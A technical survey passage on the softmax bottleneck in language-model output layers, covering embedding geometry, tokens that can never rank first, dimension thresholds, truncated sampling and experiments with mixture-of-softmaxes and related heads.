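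At d = 50, the highest probability each word received anywhere in the training text, averaged over the top 500 words in each group, was 0.004% for interior words and 44.3% for the others. A trigram model, which predicts from the two preceding words and has no embeddings, gave the interior words 20.7% by the same measure. At d = 200 the interior words still reached only 0.113%. Blending trigram predictions into a mixture of softmaxes with d = 100, wherever an interior word was likely to follow, lowered test perplexity on interior words from 645.6 to 306.7. Overall perplexity fell only from 67.4 to 67.0, since these words are rare.

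Demeter and colleagues attribute the effect to the arrangement of the embeddings rather than their dimension. Godey and Artzi support this in *Lost in Backpropagation* by proving that, for any vocabulary size, d = 2 is enough to give the top token its correct probability to any desired accuracy. If all the embeddings lie at different points on a circle, each is a corner of the hull, and a long enough h pointing towards a token's embedding brings that token's probability as close to 1 as desired. With d = 1, the embeddings lie on a line, and only the two outermost tokens can rank first.

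### Audits of released models

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 released models for tokens that can never rank first, which they call *unargmaxable*. A token can rank first if some hidden state h gives it a higher logit than each of the other V − 1 tokens in the vocabulary. Each comparison is a linear inequality in h, so the task is to find an h that satisfies all of them or prove that none exists.

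The method starts with a quick search that takes the token's own embedding as h. If another token wins, the search reflects h across the plane on which the two tokens tie, so that the original token beats the other one, and tries again. If 2,500 steps don't produce a solution, a linear programme (a standard way to decide whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution) gives an exact answer. Both the search and the linear programme allow for bias terms. Demeter and colleagues' theorem leaves bias out, and a large enough bias can put an interior token first when h is close to zero. Grivas and colleagues assumed that the entries of h stay between −100 and 100.

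| Models | Number | d | Models with tokens that can't rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, GPT-2) | 7 | not compared | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 512 | 13 |
| FAIR translation models | 4 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 500 or 512 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 256 to 1,024 | 0 |

The affected tokens were mostly junk. Of just over 400, 307 were single characters and only two were word stems, *erecti* (mainly from misspellings and rare clinical terms) and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary". Grivas and colleagues concluded that the effect on translation quality would be negligible. They considered only models that always output the most probable token and left open whether the result holds for beam search, which is more common in translation and keeps several candidate sentences at once.

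In the audit, d was also a poor predictor of which models had stuck tokens. With random embeddings for 10,000 tokens, no token should be stuck once d exceeds about 30, yet 13 models with d = 512 had stuck tokens. Stuck tokens were easier to rule out in small Bergamot models than in the larger models they were trained to imitate, although some of the small models had only a quarter as many dimensions. Three Chinese–English models from Edinburgh that differed only in their random starting weights had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that needed the exact method.

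*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied Grivas and colleagues' code to two more language models and found no such token in either. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues showed that outsiders could find these tokens in a commercial model from its outputs alone, but they did not survey models this way. Nobody seems to have published an audit as broad as the 2022 one for models released since then. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) still cites the 2022 audit among the evidence that the softmax bottleneck partly limits models in practice, but the audit's counts offer little support for that, at least for top-ranked tokens.

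### The donut

In some contexts the model should avoid the words it has just seen. After "I like tennis, baseball, golf, basketball, and", the next word is probably a sport that the speaker hasn't mentioned. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks*, call the right distribution donut-shaped. The likely words form a ring in embedding space around the listed sports, which should be unlikely. A hidden state h that raises the logits of the words in the ring tends to raise those of the listed sports too.

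Several output layers were tested on top of GPT-2 with a prompt that lists sports and should continue with one not yet listed. A single softmax over the whole vocabulary gave its highest probabilities to two listed sports, *tennis* (0.089) and *baseball* (0.075), with *football* third at 0.041. A mixture of softmaxes put four listed sports at the top, and with a pointer added, *tennis* came first again at 0.095. The layer that succeeded used one vector to score the words in the context and others for the rest of the vocabulary, so it could assign very negative logits to the listed sports. Its top three words were *football* (0.075), *volleyball* (0.058) and *soccer* (0.056).

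The geometry can force this mistake. If the embedding of *tennis* were the average of *football*, *volleyball* and *soccer*, its probability would be the geometric mean of theirs and could never fall below all three. If all four listed sports lay at that point and the three unlisted ones were equally likely, none of the seven could have a probability above 1/7. But nothing shows that GPT-2's embeddings are arranged like this. Even GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, enough for the embeddings of a few dozen sports to be linearly independent, in which case some h would produce each possible ranking of them. Chang and colleagues show the failure in a single list and don't prove that no h could avoid it, so the cause may instead be a tendency to repeat words that GPT-2 learned in training.

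### Exact and approximate relations

Grivas and colleagues describe the restriction in terms of rankings. With d = 2, a head without bias can put three tokens in any order, but it can put four tokens in only 12 of the 24 possible orders. Rearranging the embeddings generally changes which orders are missing but not how many. If one token lies inside the triangle of the other three, the missing orders include all six in which it comes first. If the embeddings form a parallelogram, every word can come first, but *king* and *woman* can never take the first two places together. The jester's sentence therefore resembles a task in which a model picks a set of labels. *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023) shows that in such tasks exponentially many label combinations are unreachable, whereas single classes that can never rank first are rare in practice.

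The strict cap of 1/4 on *king* and *woman* holds only if four embeddings satisfy an exact linear relation. Training almost never produces one, so in a real model the cap is softer and depends on how long h can be. A token can lie inside the hull without any exact relation. If it lies well inside, it stays inside when all the embeddings shift a little, and in a head without bias no h of any length can make it the most likely token. But enclosing a token on every side takes at least d + 1 other embeddings, which is more than 7,000 in Kimi K3. For the donut, even an approximate relation causes difficulty, because the closer the listed words lie to the average of the unlisted ones, the longer h has to be to separate them.

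## How much the limit matters for the likely tokens

An error on a token whose true probability is one in a million barely changes the loss, but an error on one of two leading candidates can double the perplexity at that position. This happens in the jester's sentence when the embeddings form an exact parallelogram. The practical effect of the softmax bottleneck therefore depends largely on how many likely tokens a head can get right at once. That number is in the hundreds if d is in the thousands and the embeddings have no special relation to one another.

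### One token in two dimensions

As Godey and Artzi proved, d = 2 is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability. If the embeddings lie at equal distances on a circle of radius 1 and h points at the top token, only the length of h has to be right. At length zero, every token has probability 1/V. As h gets longer, the probability of the top token rises smoothly towards 1, so at some length it equals the true value. (The true probability of a top token is never below 1/V.)

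Placing the token embeddings on a circle lets a model set the top token's probability but not the others. If the top token should have 0.9, nearly all of the remaining 0.1 goes to its two neighbours on the circle, whichever words they are. With the 163,840 tokens of Kimi K3, neighbouring embeddings are also so close together that the hidden state h needs a length of about 3.9 billion to reach 0.9. The top two logits would then both be near 3.9 billion and differ by 2.9, but 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers of that size only in steps of 256.

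The proposition holds only with unlimited precision. Godey and Artzi use it to argue that the bottleneck harms models mainly during training, through the gradients.

### Several tokens at the top

The convex hull of the embeddings also determines which tokens can share first place. A token can rank first only if it is a corner of the hull. Two tokens can share first place, with all others much less likely, only if the line between them is an edge of the hull. For k tokens to do this, they must span a face that contains no other token. If the embeddings of *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* form an exact parallelogram, *king* and *woman* cannot share first place in this way because they are at opposite corners, and a diagonal is not an edge.

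In a plane, any polygon with more than three corners has diagonals, so the head fails on some pairs of tokens. In three dimensions, it fails on some pairs with more than four corners. But in four dimensions, there are shapes with any number of corners in which an edge joins every pair. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) use this geometry in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* to find the exact threshold. There is a W that lets the head divide the probability equally among any k tokens, with almost none for the rest, if and only if d is at least 2k.

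To see that 2k dimensions are enough, give each token v its own number t<sub>v</sub> and use its powers as the embedding:

$$w_v = (t_v,\ t_v^2,\ \dots,\ t_v^{d})$$

The token's logit is then a polynomial in t<sub>v</sub>, and the entries of h are its coefficients. For a set S of k tokens, choose

$$q(t) = -\prod_{i \in S} (t - t_i)^2$$

This polynomial has degree 2k, is zero at the k chosen tokens, and is negative at every other token. The vector h has no entry for the constant term, but dropping that term shifts all logits equally, so the probabilities don't change. Multiplying h by a large enough factor makes the other tokens' probabilities as small as desired.

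Fewer dimensions are not enough because of a theorem by Johann Radon. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point, as the two diagonals of a parallelogram do. Neither group can then have all its logits above all those of the other. If d is even, the smaller group has at most d/2 + 1 tokens, so some set of that size or smaller can never have the highest logits. For d = 2 and four tokens, either one token lies inside the triangle of the others, which is the stuck token, or two diagonals cross, which is the jester's problem.

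Equal probabilities are the hardest case. Suppose a hidden vector h gives k tokens the same logit, higher than that of any other token. If the embeddings of those k tokens are linearly independent, adding a second vector to h can adjust their logits to match any unequal probabilities. The second vector also changes the other tokens' logits, but a large enough multiple of h keeps them well below those of the k tokens.

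### Random embeddings

No training procedure would arrange embeddings along such a curve, but Basri and Jacobs showed that a head doesn't need that arrangement. Their bounds imply that even a randomly initialized W can give accurate probabilities to the top m tokens for rather large m, and their experiments with random and trained matrices support this. They also bound the number of probabilities that any trained W can specify. The dimension of h already gives one upper limit, since its d numbers can't set more than d probabilities independently.

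The forum post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* outlines the proof. For m tokens picked at random, many vectors h give all of them the same logit, say 1. The proof uses the only such h that is a combination of those tokens' embeddings. The main step is to show that, with high probability, every other token gets a lower logit.

A rough calculation shows how large m can be. Let the rows of W be random vectors of length about 1. In a space of many dimensions they are almost perpendicular, so h is close to the sum of the m chosen rows and has a length of about √m. The logit of any other token is then a random number with mean 0 and a typical size of √(m/(d − m)). The largest of V such numbers is about √(2 ln V) times the typical size, and it stays below 1 as long as

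$$m < \frac{d}{1 + 2\ln V}$$

The vocabulary enters only through its logarithm, so doubling V hardly matters, while doubling d doubles m.

| Model | d | V | Equal shares for any set, best W | Equal shares for a typical set, random W (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' Penn Treebank model | 400 | 10,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2,560 | 248,320 | 1,280 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 163,840 | 3,584 | 290 |

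In most sentences far fewer than 290 tokens are serious candidates, though hundreds of names are plausible after "The baby's name is". Zucchet and colleagues also analysed random embeddings, allowing for small errors in the hidden states. They found that d must then grow like k log(V/k), which has the same form as the rough calculation, and that the loss increases slightly as a result.

These results show that a suitable h exists, but the network still has to find it. The forum post's author doubts that a trained network could compute the h from the proof, because that requires inverting a different matrix for every context. The post describes an easier method, in which each token has a *hash*, a small random set of coordinates, and its row of W has positive weights on those coordinates. The network sets h to 1 on every coordinate in a likely token's hash and to 0 elsewhere, which gives all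 likely tokens the highest possible logit. Another token gets the same logit only if the likely tokens' hashes happen to cover its whole hash, like a false positive in a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set.

Suppose that d is 1,000, each hash has 10 coordinates and 20 tokens are likely. At most 200 coordinates are then set to 1, so the chance that these include all 10 of an unrelated token's coordinates is about one in ten million. With 100,000 tokens, an unrelated token would get the same probability as the likely tokens in about 1% of contexts. A small network with one hidden layer, trained to spread probability evenly over random sets of tokens, learned something close to this. It rarely failed, and when it did, it usually put a single extra token at the top. The post says there is no evidence that large language models use the method, but it does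 show that training can find good hidden states for many more tokens than dimensions, at least in a toy task.

### *King* and *woman* again

A head that can handle hundreds of tokens can still fail on two, because the sets of likely words in real sentences are not random. The cap of 1/4 on *king* and *woman* holds only if the four word vectors form an exact parallelogram. Four random vectors of length 1 in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the sums of opposite corners differ by a vector ε of length about 2. Considering only these four words, an h of length 2.2 is then enough to give *king* and *woman* 0.45 each. If ε had length 0.01, h would need a length of at least 440.

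The cap therefore applies only where training has created the relation, and Chang and McCallum's measurements suggest that the relation holds only roughly. In the jester example, GPT-2's probabilities for the four words imply that h · ε was about 2.5. With that value, the head could have given *king* and *woman* up to 0.387 each, so the near-parallelogram alone doesn't explain why *woman* got only 0.05.

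Something similar happened in a 2023 probe of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which put about 67% on *woman*. With that much on *woman*, *king* could have had at most 3.3% if the four embeddings formed an exact parallelogram. The model's answers also changed with the order of the words, which a capacity limit explains poorly. For a fixed W and a fixed target, the loss is convex in h, so there is a single best compromise. If both orders call for an even split, a network limited only by its head would produce the same compromise for both.

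A learned bias, such as a preference for the word in a certain position, fits the changing answers better. The test can't rule out that people share such a preference, in which case the true distributions also depend on the order. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 further on human feedback, which doesn't reward accurate next-token probabilities. Nobody seems to have repeated the probe on a newer model.

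### Fitting the training text without a network

Removing the network is a more general way to separate the head's errors from the network's. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) does this with the Pythia models, whose complete training text is public. A context's *empirical next-token distribution* gives, for each token, the fraction of the context's occurrences in the training text that are followed by that token. A model that could give every context any distribution would minimize its training loss by matching these fractions exactly.

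A string of 20 or more tokens rarely occurs twice, so a uniform sample of contexts would be almost useless. Izzo grouped contexts by length and number of occurrences and drew equal numbers from each group where possible, about 84,000 in total. Izzo compared distributions by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The model's distribution was within 0.0056 of the empirical one for 20% of the sample, but the rest included many contexts with large differences.

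To find out how much of this was due to the bottleneck, Izzo discarded the transformer and kept only the softmax head. Each context got its own vector of 2,560 numbers, the hidden dimension of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and these vectors and W were trained directly to match the empirical distributions. Zero counts cause no trouble here, unlike in the log-probability matrix A, because the loss compares the softmax output with the counts. The trained vectors and W fit far better than any fully trained Pythia model, including the one with 12 billion parameters. On this sample, the bottleneck accounts for only a small part of the models' error.

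Izzo concludes that natural language does not have high rank for these distributions, but cautions that the sample is small. The models made about 300 billion predictions during training, and the 84,000 contexts in the sample are much easier to fit. However, those contexts occur about 254 billion times in the text.

The threshold of Zucchet and colleagues is a reason to expect the result to partly hold in a larger sample. With d = 2,560, there is a W that can match any distribution over up to 1,280 tokens, for any number of contexts. Most long contexts have far fewer distinct successors than that, though very short and common ones, such as a single *the*, have many more. As with the circle, the necessary W and h may be impractical.

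How much the limit matters also depends on the zeros in the counts. The true distribution presumably gives a small probability to many tokens that never followed a context in the training text. A head that matches the counts only has to give all of these tokens probabilities near zero, but to match the true distribution it would have to rank them correctly.

Random variation between training runs explains part of the models' error. Izzo compared runs that differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training text. Runs of the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, differed more from one another on average than from the empirical distributions. Runs of the two larger models in the comparison differed less from one another than from the empirical distributions, so most of their error was common to all runs. The fit without a network suggests that most of this common error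 comes from the layers below the head or from training.

### The tail and truncated sampling

The head has to make its compromises somewhere, and unlikely tokens are the cheapest place. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, start from a standard result on low-rank approximation. If A′ is the model's table of log-probabilities, its total squared error is at least

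$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(A') \le d+1} \lVert A - A' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=d+2}^{V} \sigma_i^2$$

where σ<sub>i</sub> is the i-th largest singular value of A. This sum counts all tokens equally. Doubling the probability of a token from one in a billion to two in a billion adds as much to it as doubling a probability from 0.2 to 0.4. The training loss weights each token by its true probability, so training favours a table that is accurate for likely tokens and careless about the rest.

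Putting a little probability on senseless tokens hardly affects perplexity, but it does affect generated text. If a model puts 1% of its probability on such tokens at each step, its perplexity rises by only about 1%. But if it generates 200 tokens by sampling from its distributions, the chance that at least one is senseless is 87%. Developers usually avoid this with truncated sampling, which discards tokens below some probability before drawing.

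Finlayson and colleagues prove that a probability threshold can guarantee that every token above it is possible in the language. If the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ, it gives every token at least a fraction exp(−δ) of its true probability. The model can therefore overestimate any token's probability by at most 1 − exp(−δ), so a token with a higher probability than that must be possible. But if the model gives any token half its true probability, δ is at least 0.693 and the threshold is at least 0.5. Developers use much lower thresholds in practice, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tokens they keep are possible.

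Finlayson and colleagues also use W itself to find possible tokens. If h is the best hidden state for a context, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is zero, which means that

$$W^\top \hat{p} = W^\top p^*$$

where p̂ is the model's distribution and p\* the true one. In other words, the average embedding is the same under both. The true distribution must be one of those that satisfy this equation. If none of them gives a certain token zero probability, the token must be possible.

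The example with *tea*, *coffee* and *soup* shows how the equation helps. In context P, the true probabilities were 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, and the compromise W = (1, −1, 0) gave 0.524, 0.174 and 0.302. The average embedding is 0.35 in both cases. If δ is known to be 0.4, the threshold alone is 0.33 and keeps only *tea*, although *soup* is just as likely. The equation shows that neither *soup* nor *coffee* can have zero probability. If *soup* had zero probability, *coffee* would need 0.325 to keep the average at 0.35, but with δ = 0.4 it can have at most 0.26. If *coffee* had zero probability, *soup* would need 0.65, but it can have at most 0.45. The method therefore keeps both words.

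Finlayson and colleagues call this basis-aware sampling. In a pilot study, it outperformed threshold-based methods in automatic and human evaluations of open-ended text when the model stayed close to its most likely tokens. They suggest that ordinary truncation already hides most of the bottleneck's errors, which would explain why language models work well despite it. Their method assumes that the network finds the best h for every context. Izzo's fit suggests that real networks are often far from the best h, so the equation holds only roughly.

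### Ambiguous contexts and small models

Truncation doesn't help if the correct distribution is itself wide. Zucchet and colleagues measure the width of a distribution by its *effective support size*, the exponential of its entropy, which equals k when k tokens are equally likely. They trained small transformers on text they generated from the three-word statistics of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, so they knew the true distribution after every pair of words. Among contexts that were equally common in training, the models made larger errors on those with a larger effective support size. They consistently gave too much probability to words outside the true set of next words.

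Their default model had four layers and 4 million parameters. More parameters or more training steps reduced the errors for all contexts alike. A larger d mainly helped with contexts that had many possible next words, and made almost no difference where only one word could follow. This is consistent with the 2k threshold, but training directly on the true distributions, instead of on one sampled word at a time, had the same selective effect. Wide distributions are also hard to learn from samples, so an error on an ambiguous context is not by itself a sign of the bottleneck. Izzo's study found that the Pythia models also have difficulty with common high-entropy contexts, but this too may not be due to the bottleneck.

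The limit should affect small models most. Pythia-70m has d = 512, and with about 50,000 tokens and random embeddings, the rough formula gives a limit of only about 23 equally likely tokens. Godey and Artzi cite earlier work by Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) as evidence that the mismatch between d and V may cause the performance of small models to level off. But a small d usually comes with a smaller network, so it is hard to separate the effect of the head from that of the network.

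Zucchet and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a released model, OLMo-2 1B. The true distribution of natural text is unknown, so they used the larger OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in. They estimated how common a context was by counting similar hidden states in a sample of text. Among equally common contexts, the ambiguous ones were again harder for the model. Some rare contexts were exceptions, where the two models agreed closely on the next token. Zucchet and colleagues found that the models were copying from earlier in the context in these cases.

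## Changing the output layer without a memory

Before anyone proposed copying as a remedy for the softmax bottleneck, researchers tried to remove it by changing how the head turns the hidden state into probabilities. These heads store nothing from the context, but experiments with them test whether a model predicts better without the rank limit, which is an assumption behind the case for copying.

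### A weighted average of softmaxes

The mixture of softmaxes, which Yang and colleagues proposed together with their theorem, gives each context K hidden states. The network's last layer produces a vector g. The head multiplies g by K learned matrices and applies a nonlinear function (tanh) to each result, which yields h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>K</sub>. It then computes a separate softmax for each of them, always with the same W, and averages the K distributions:

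$$p(v \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h_k)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h_k)}$$

The weights π<sub>k</sub> sum to one. The head also computes them from g, so they change with the context. With K = 1, this is the standard head.

Extra hidden states can help with the jester's sentence. Suppose that d = 2 and the four embeddings form an exact parallelogram, with *king* at (3, 3), *woman* at (−3, −3), *man* at (3, −3) and *queen* at (−3, 3). A single hidden state cannot give both *king* and *woman* more than 1/4. In a mixture of two softmaxes, h<sub>1</sub> = (1, 1) gives *king* 0.995 and h<sub>2</sub> = (−1, −1) gives *woman* 0.995. With equal weights, the mixture gives *king* and *woman* 0.498 each, and *man* and *queen* 0.005 together.

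The mixture of contexts can't do this because it averages the hidden states before the softmax and so stays within the rank limit. The average of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), so all four words get probability 1/4. Averaging each token's K logits instead gives the same result, because a dot product is linear in h.

### The logarithm of a sum

The rank theorem depends on the logarithm undoing the exponential. In a mixture of softmaxes, the logarithm acts on a sum of several exponentials and can't undo them one by one.

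With d = 1 and W = (1, −1, 0) for *tea*, *coffee* and *soup*, a single softmax gives log-odds relative to *soup* of h for *tea* and −h for *coffee*. These always add up to zero, so the table of log-odds has rank 1. An equal mixture of the softmax outputs for h = 2 and h = −2 gives *tea* and *coffee* a probability of 0.441 each and *soup* 0.117, so both log-odds are 1.325. A table that contains this context and one computed with a single softmax at nonzero h has rank 2, although d is still 1.

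High rank doesn't mean the head can produce every distribution. In Yang and colleagues' Penn Treebank model, the trained head's output depends only on g, which has 620 entries, so the distributions it can produce form a surface of at most 620 dimensions in a space of 9,999. A standard head's surface is flat in log-odds, but the mixture's is curved, so points on it can span thousands of independent directions. Rank counts those directions.

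### Tests on recurrent networks

Yang and colleagues put the mixture on top of recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and were the leading language models in 2017. When they used 15 softmaxes on the Penn Treebank, they reduced d from 400 to 280 to keep the number of parameters comparable. The table gives test perplexities without the final fine-tuning step they applied to their best models. Switchboard consists of telephone conversations, and 1B Word contains about a billion words with a vocabulary of 100,000.

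| Text | Standard head | Mixture of contexts | Mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 58.95 | 57.55 | 55.97 |
| WikiText-2 | 65.40 | 65.98 | 63.33 |
| Switchboard | 34.66 | 33.29 | 32.73 |
| 1B Word | 42.77 | not reported | 37.10 |

With fine-tuning and dynamic evaluation, the mixture reached a perplexity of 47.69 on the Penn Treebank and 40.68 on WikiText-2, improving on the previous records of 51.1 and 44.3. Dynamic evaluation keeps adjusting the model's weights while it reads the test text. The 1B Word result is the most striking, because the mixture had slightly fewer parameters than the standard model (113 million against 119 million) and Yang and colleagues hadn't tuned its settings. It also had lower perplexity on the training text, 36.39 against 41.47, so it fitted the data better rather than just overfitting less.

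The mixture of contexts is the important control because it has the same extra matrices as the mixture of softmaxes but no higher rank than the standard head. On WikiText-2 it did slightly worse than the standard head. It achieved almost half of the mixture of softmaxes' gain on the Penn Treebank and about 70% on Switchboard, so much of the improvement on those two datasets does not come from higher rank.

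Yang and colleagues also compared their results with those of a neural cache, which assigns probability to tokens that followed similar hidden states earlier in the text. On WikiText-2, a standard recurrent model with a cache had a perplexity of 52.0, while the fine-tuned mixture without dynamic evaluation had 61.45.

To connect the gains with rank, Yang and colleagues estimated the rank of each model's log-probabilities on the Penn Treebank test set. For the mixture of softmaxes it was 9,981 out of a possible 10,000, while the other two heads stayed at their d. They then varied K:

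| Softmaxes (K) | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

They read this as strong support for their theory, because perplexity falls as rank rises and stops falling when the rank reaches its maximum. The sizes of the drops fit the theory less well. Replacing the standard head with three softmaxes raises the rank from 400 to 6,467 but lowers perplexity by only 0.3, while going from 10 to 15 softmaxes adds eight to the rank and lowers perplexity by 0.36.

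Their character-level control is better evidence. The mixture brought no gain there because V was already far below d. If the extra matrices alone made the mixture better, they should have helped there too. But the control used a different task and a network with a single recurrent layer, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain on words comes from rank.

The mixture also took 1.9 times as long to train on the Penn Treebank, 2.5 times on WikiText-2 and 3.8 times on 1B Word, with equal batch sizes. In most settings the slowdown was two- to threefold, but it reached 6.4 times on a single graphics processor, because the K softmaxes needed so much memory that each batch had to be split into smaller pieces.

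### Cheaper nonlinear heads

A head can also escape the rank limit with a single softmax if it bends the logits first. Kanai and colleagues multiply each token's exponential by the sigmoid of its logit, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which lies between 0 and 1. They call the result sigsoftmax. Its logarithm, apart from the constant for the context, is

$$2z - \log(1 + e^{z})$$

This curve has a slope of nearly 2 for very negative logits and nearly 1 for large positive ones, so the log-probabilities are no longer linear in h. On the Penn Treebank, the rank rose from 402 to 4,640 without additional parameters.

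In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities*, Ganea, Gelly and colleagues (2019) learned the curve during training. Their head passes every logit through the same increasing function, made of up to a million short line segments with learned slopes. On the Penn Treebank it lowered test perplexity from 58.37 to 57.25, and an epoch (one pass through the training text) took about 70 seconds instead of 60. The mixture of softmaxes reached 56.43 but took about 150 seconds per epoch.

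Both methods use increasing functions, which preserve the order of the tokens, so a token that can never rank first under the standard head still can't. In the exact parallelogram, if *king* and *woman* have equal logits, at least one of the other two words must have a logit at least as high. At least three words, including *king*, then have at least the probability of *king*, so *king* and *woman* can get at most 1/3 each. The limit is 1/4 for the standard head, and a mixture of softmaxes has no such limit.

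*Mixtape* (Yang, Luong and colleagues, 2019) is a faster version of the mixture of softmaxes. Like the mixture of contexts, it averages the logits before a single softmax, but it uses a separate set of weights for each token. No single averaged vector can then replace the K hidden states, so the rank limit no longer holds. To save time, it uses only four hidden states and lets all rare tokens share one set of weights. On 1B Word, it reached a perplexity of 36.52, slightly better than the 37.10 of the mixture of softmaxes. With the same memory budget, training took about 60% longer than with a standard head, while the mixture of softmaxes took more than eight times as long.

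In the language-modelling tests, 90% of the vocabulary shared weights, and for those tokens the head is a mixture of contexts with the old rank limit. Giving every token its own weights did not improve the score (36.77). Any gain *Mixtape* made over the standard head on 1B Word therefore did not need high rank for the 90,000 rarest tokens.

### Does higher rank lower perplexity?

Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, tested the link between rank and perplexity directly. They retrained each kind of head with 11 random seeds on the same recurrent network. They also built a family of curves that includes the standard softmax and sigsoftmax as special cases. Each curve has a slope of 1 above some point and a steeper slope below it, with a smooth bend in between. They fixed the point and the steeper slope before training. The table shows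 the mean results, and "generalized sigsoftmax" is one member of this family.

| Head | Rank, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Rank, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 402 | 57.08 | 402 | 64.63 |
| Sigsoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 | 6,634 | 64.35 |
| Generalized sigsoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 | 10,122 | 64.50 |
| Learned increasing function | 496 | 56.80 | 524 | 64.16 |
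| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 54.91 | 15,734 | 61.96 |

Generalized sigsoftmax has 22 times the rank of the standard head on the Penn Treebank, but the difference in perplexity is within the noise. The learned function does better with a rank barely above the standard one. Parthiban and colleagues froze its slopes at their random starting values, and it worked equally well (56.82 against 56.81). With frozen slopes, it fit the training text worse than the standard head but did better on the test, so they attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that the function hinders memorization.

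Across 72 combinations of settings on the Penn Treebank and 36 on WikiText-2, higher rank correlated with lower perplexity at about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Excluding outliers lowered the correlation to 0.24 and 0.21 respectively. Cutting off part of a range tends to weaken any correlation, so these two figures are weaker evidence than the table. Parthiban and colleagues also raised the rank of a mixture without changing K by reducing dropout, the random switching-off of parts of the network during training, and perplexity then got worse.

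These results refute the idea that raising the rank is enough. They are weaker evidence against the mixture, because applying the same increasing function to every logit gives the model only limited extra freedom, and the mixture still had the lowest perplexity by a clear margin. Parthiban and colleagues attribute the mixture's advantage to unequal settings. Yang and colleagues had given it a g of 620 numbers, while the standard model's last layer had 400. Each added softmax also has its own matrix, so going from K = 1 to K = 20 increases the Penn Treebank model from 19.05 to 22.37 million parameters.

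For a fairer comparison, they set both g and the embeddings to 280 dimensions in the mixture and 340 in the standard model, which gave each model about 17.5 million parameters. They also tuned the regularization of both. The mixture then had a perplexity of 56.39 and the standard model 56.45, a difference well within chance (p = 0.62). A standard head with d = 340 can't have a rank above 342, even with a bias, so a low-rank model predicted about as well as a nearly full-rank one.

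This test is limited because both models were worse than the full-size mixture at 54.91, and the mixture's ability to use a wide g with a small W may be a real advantage. The mixture of contexts has the same ability, so this advantage doesn't come from high rank. In Parthiban and colleagues' own training setup, the mixture of contexts reached 55.81 on the Penn Treebank, more than half the way from the standard head to the mixture of softmaxes.

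They also questioned the rank estimates. The usual method counts every singular value too large to be rounding error, whereas they counted how many are needed to account for 99.9% of the table's sum of squares. On the Penn Treebank, that number was 52 for the standard head, 100 for sigsoftmax and 81 for the mixture of softmaxes. At 99.999%, it was 306, 1,038 and 6,428. The mixture's additional directions are real but contribute very little to the sum of squares. The measure counts all tokens equally, however, so a small change in the table could still matter if it affected the likely tokens.

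The evidence that rank matters is now strongest on 1B Word, which Parthiban and colleagues did not test. The mixture did about 5.7 points better there, and the dataset is so large that overfitting is unlikely. But without a mixture of contexts for comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from rank and how much from the extra matrices.

### Transformers and recent models

All the experiments on rank used recurrent networks. In transformers, the gains have been smaller. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) trained dozens of variants of one transformer (223 million parameters, d = 768) to fill in missing stretches of web text, keeping all other settings fixed. A mixture of softmaxes reduced the final loss from 1.838 to 1.821, which lowers perplexity by about 1.7%. Early in training, its loss was higher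 than the standard model's (2.227 against 2.182). The mixture also slowed training from 3.50 steps per second to 2.24.

On other tasks, the mixture raised the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 71.66 to 76.77, but it did slightly worse at summarizing news and answering questions. Replacing the activation function inside the network's layers with SwiGLU lowered the loss to 1.789, a reduction nearly three times the mixture's, without slowing the model. It also raised the SuperGLUE score to 76.00.

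*Mixtape* did somewhat better in translation, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. A transformer with its head scored 29.3 from English to German and 43.9 from English to French, compared with 29.0 and 43.0 with the standard head.

No recent large language model appears to use a mixture of softmaxes. In October 2026, Godey and Artzi still described a single linear head as the standard design. One likely reason is memory. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens and Kimi K3's vocabulary, one table of probabilities in 32-bit numbers takes 2.7 gigabytes, and the 15 tables for a mixture of 15 softmaxes would take 40 gigabytes.

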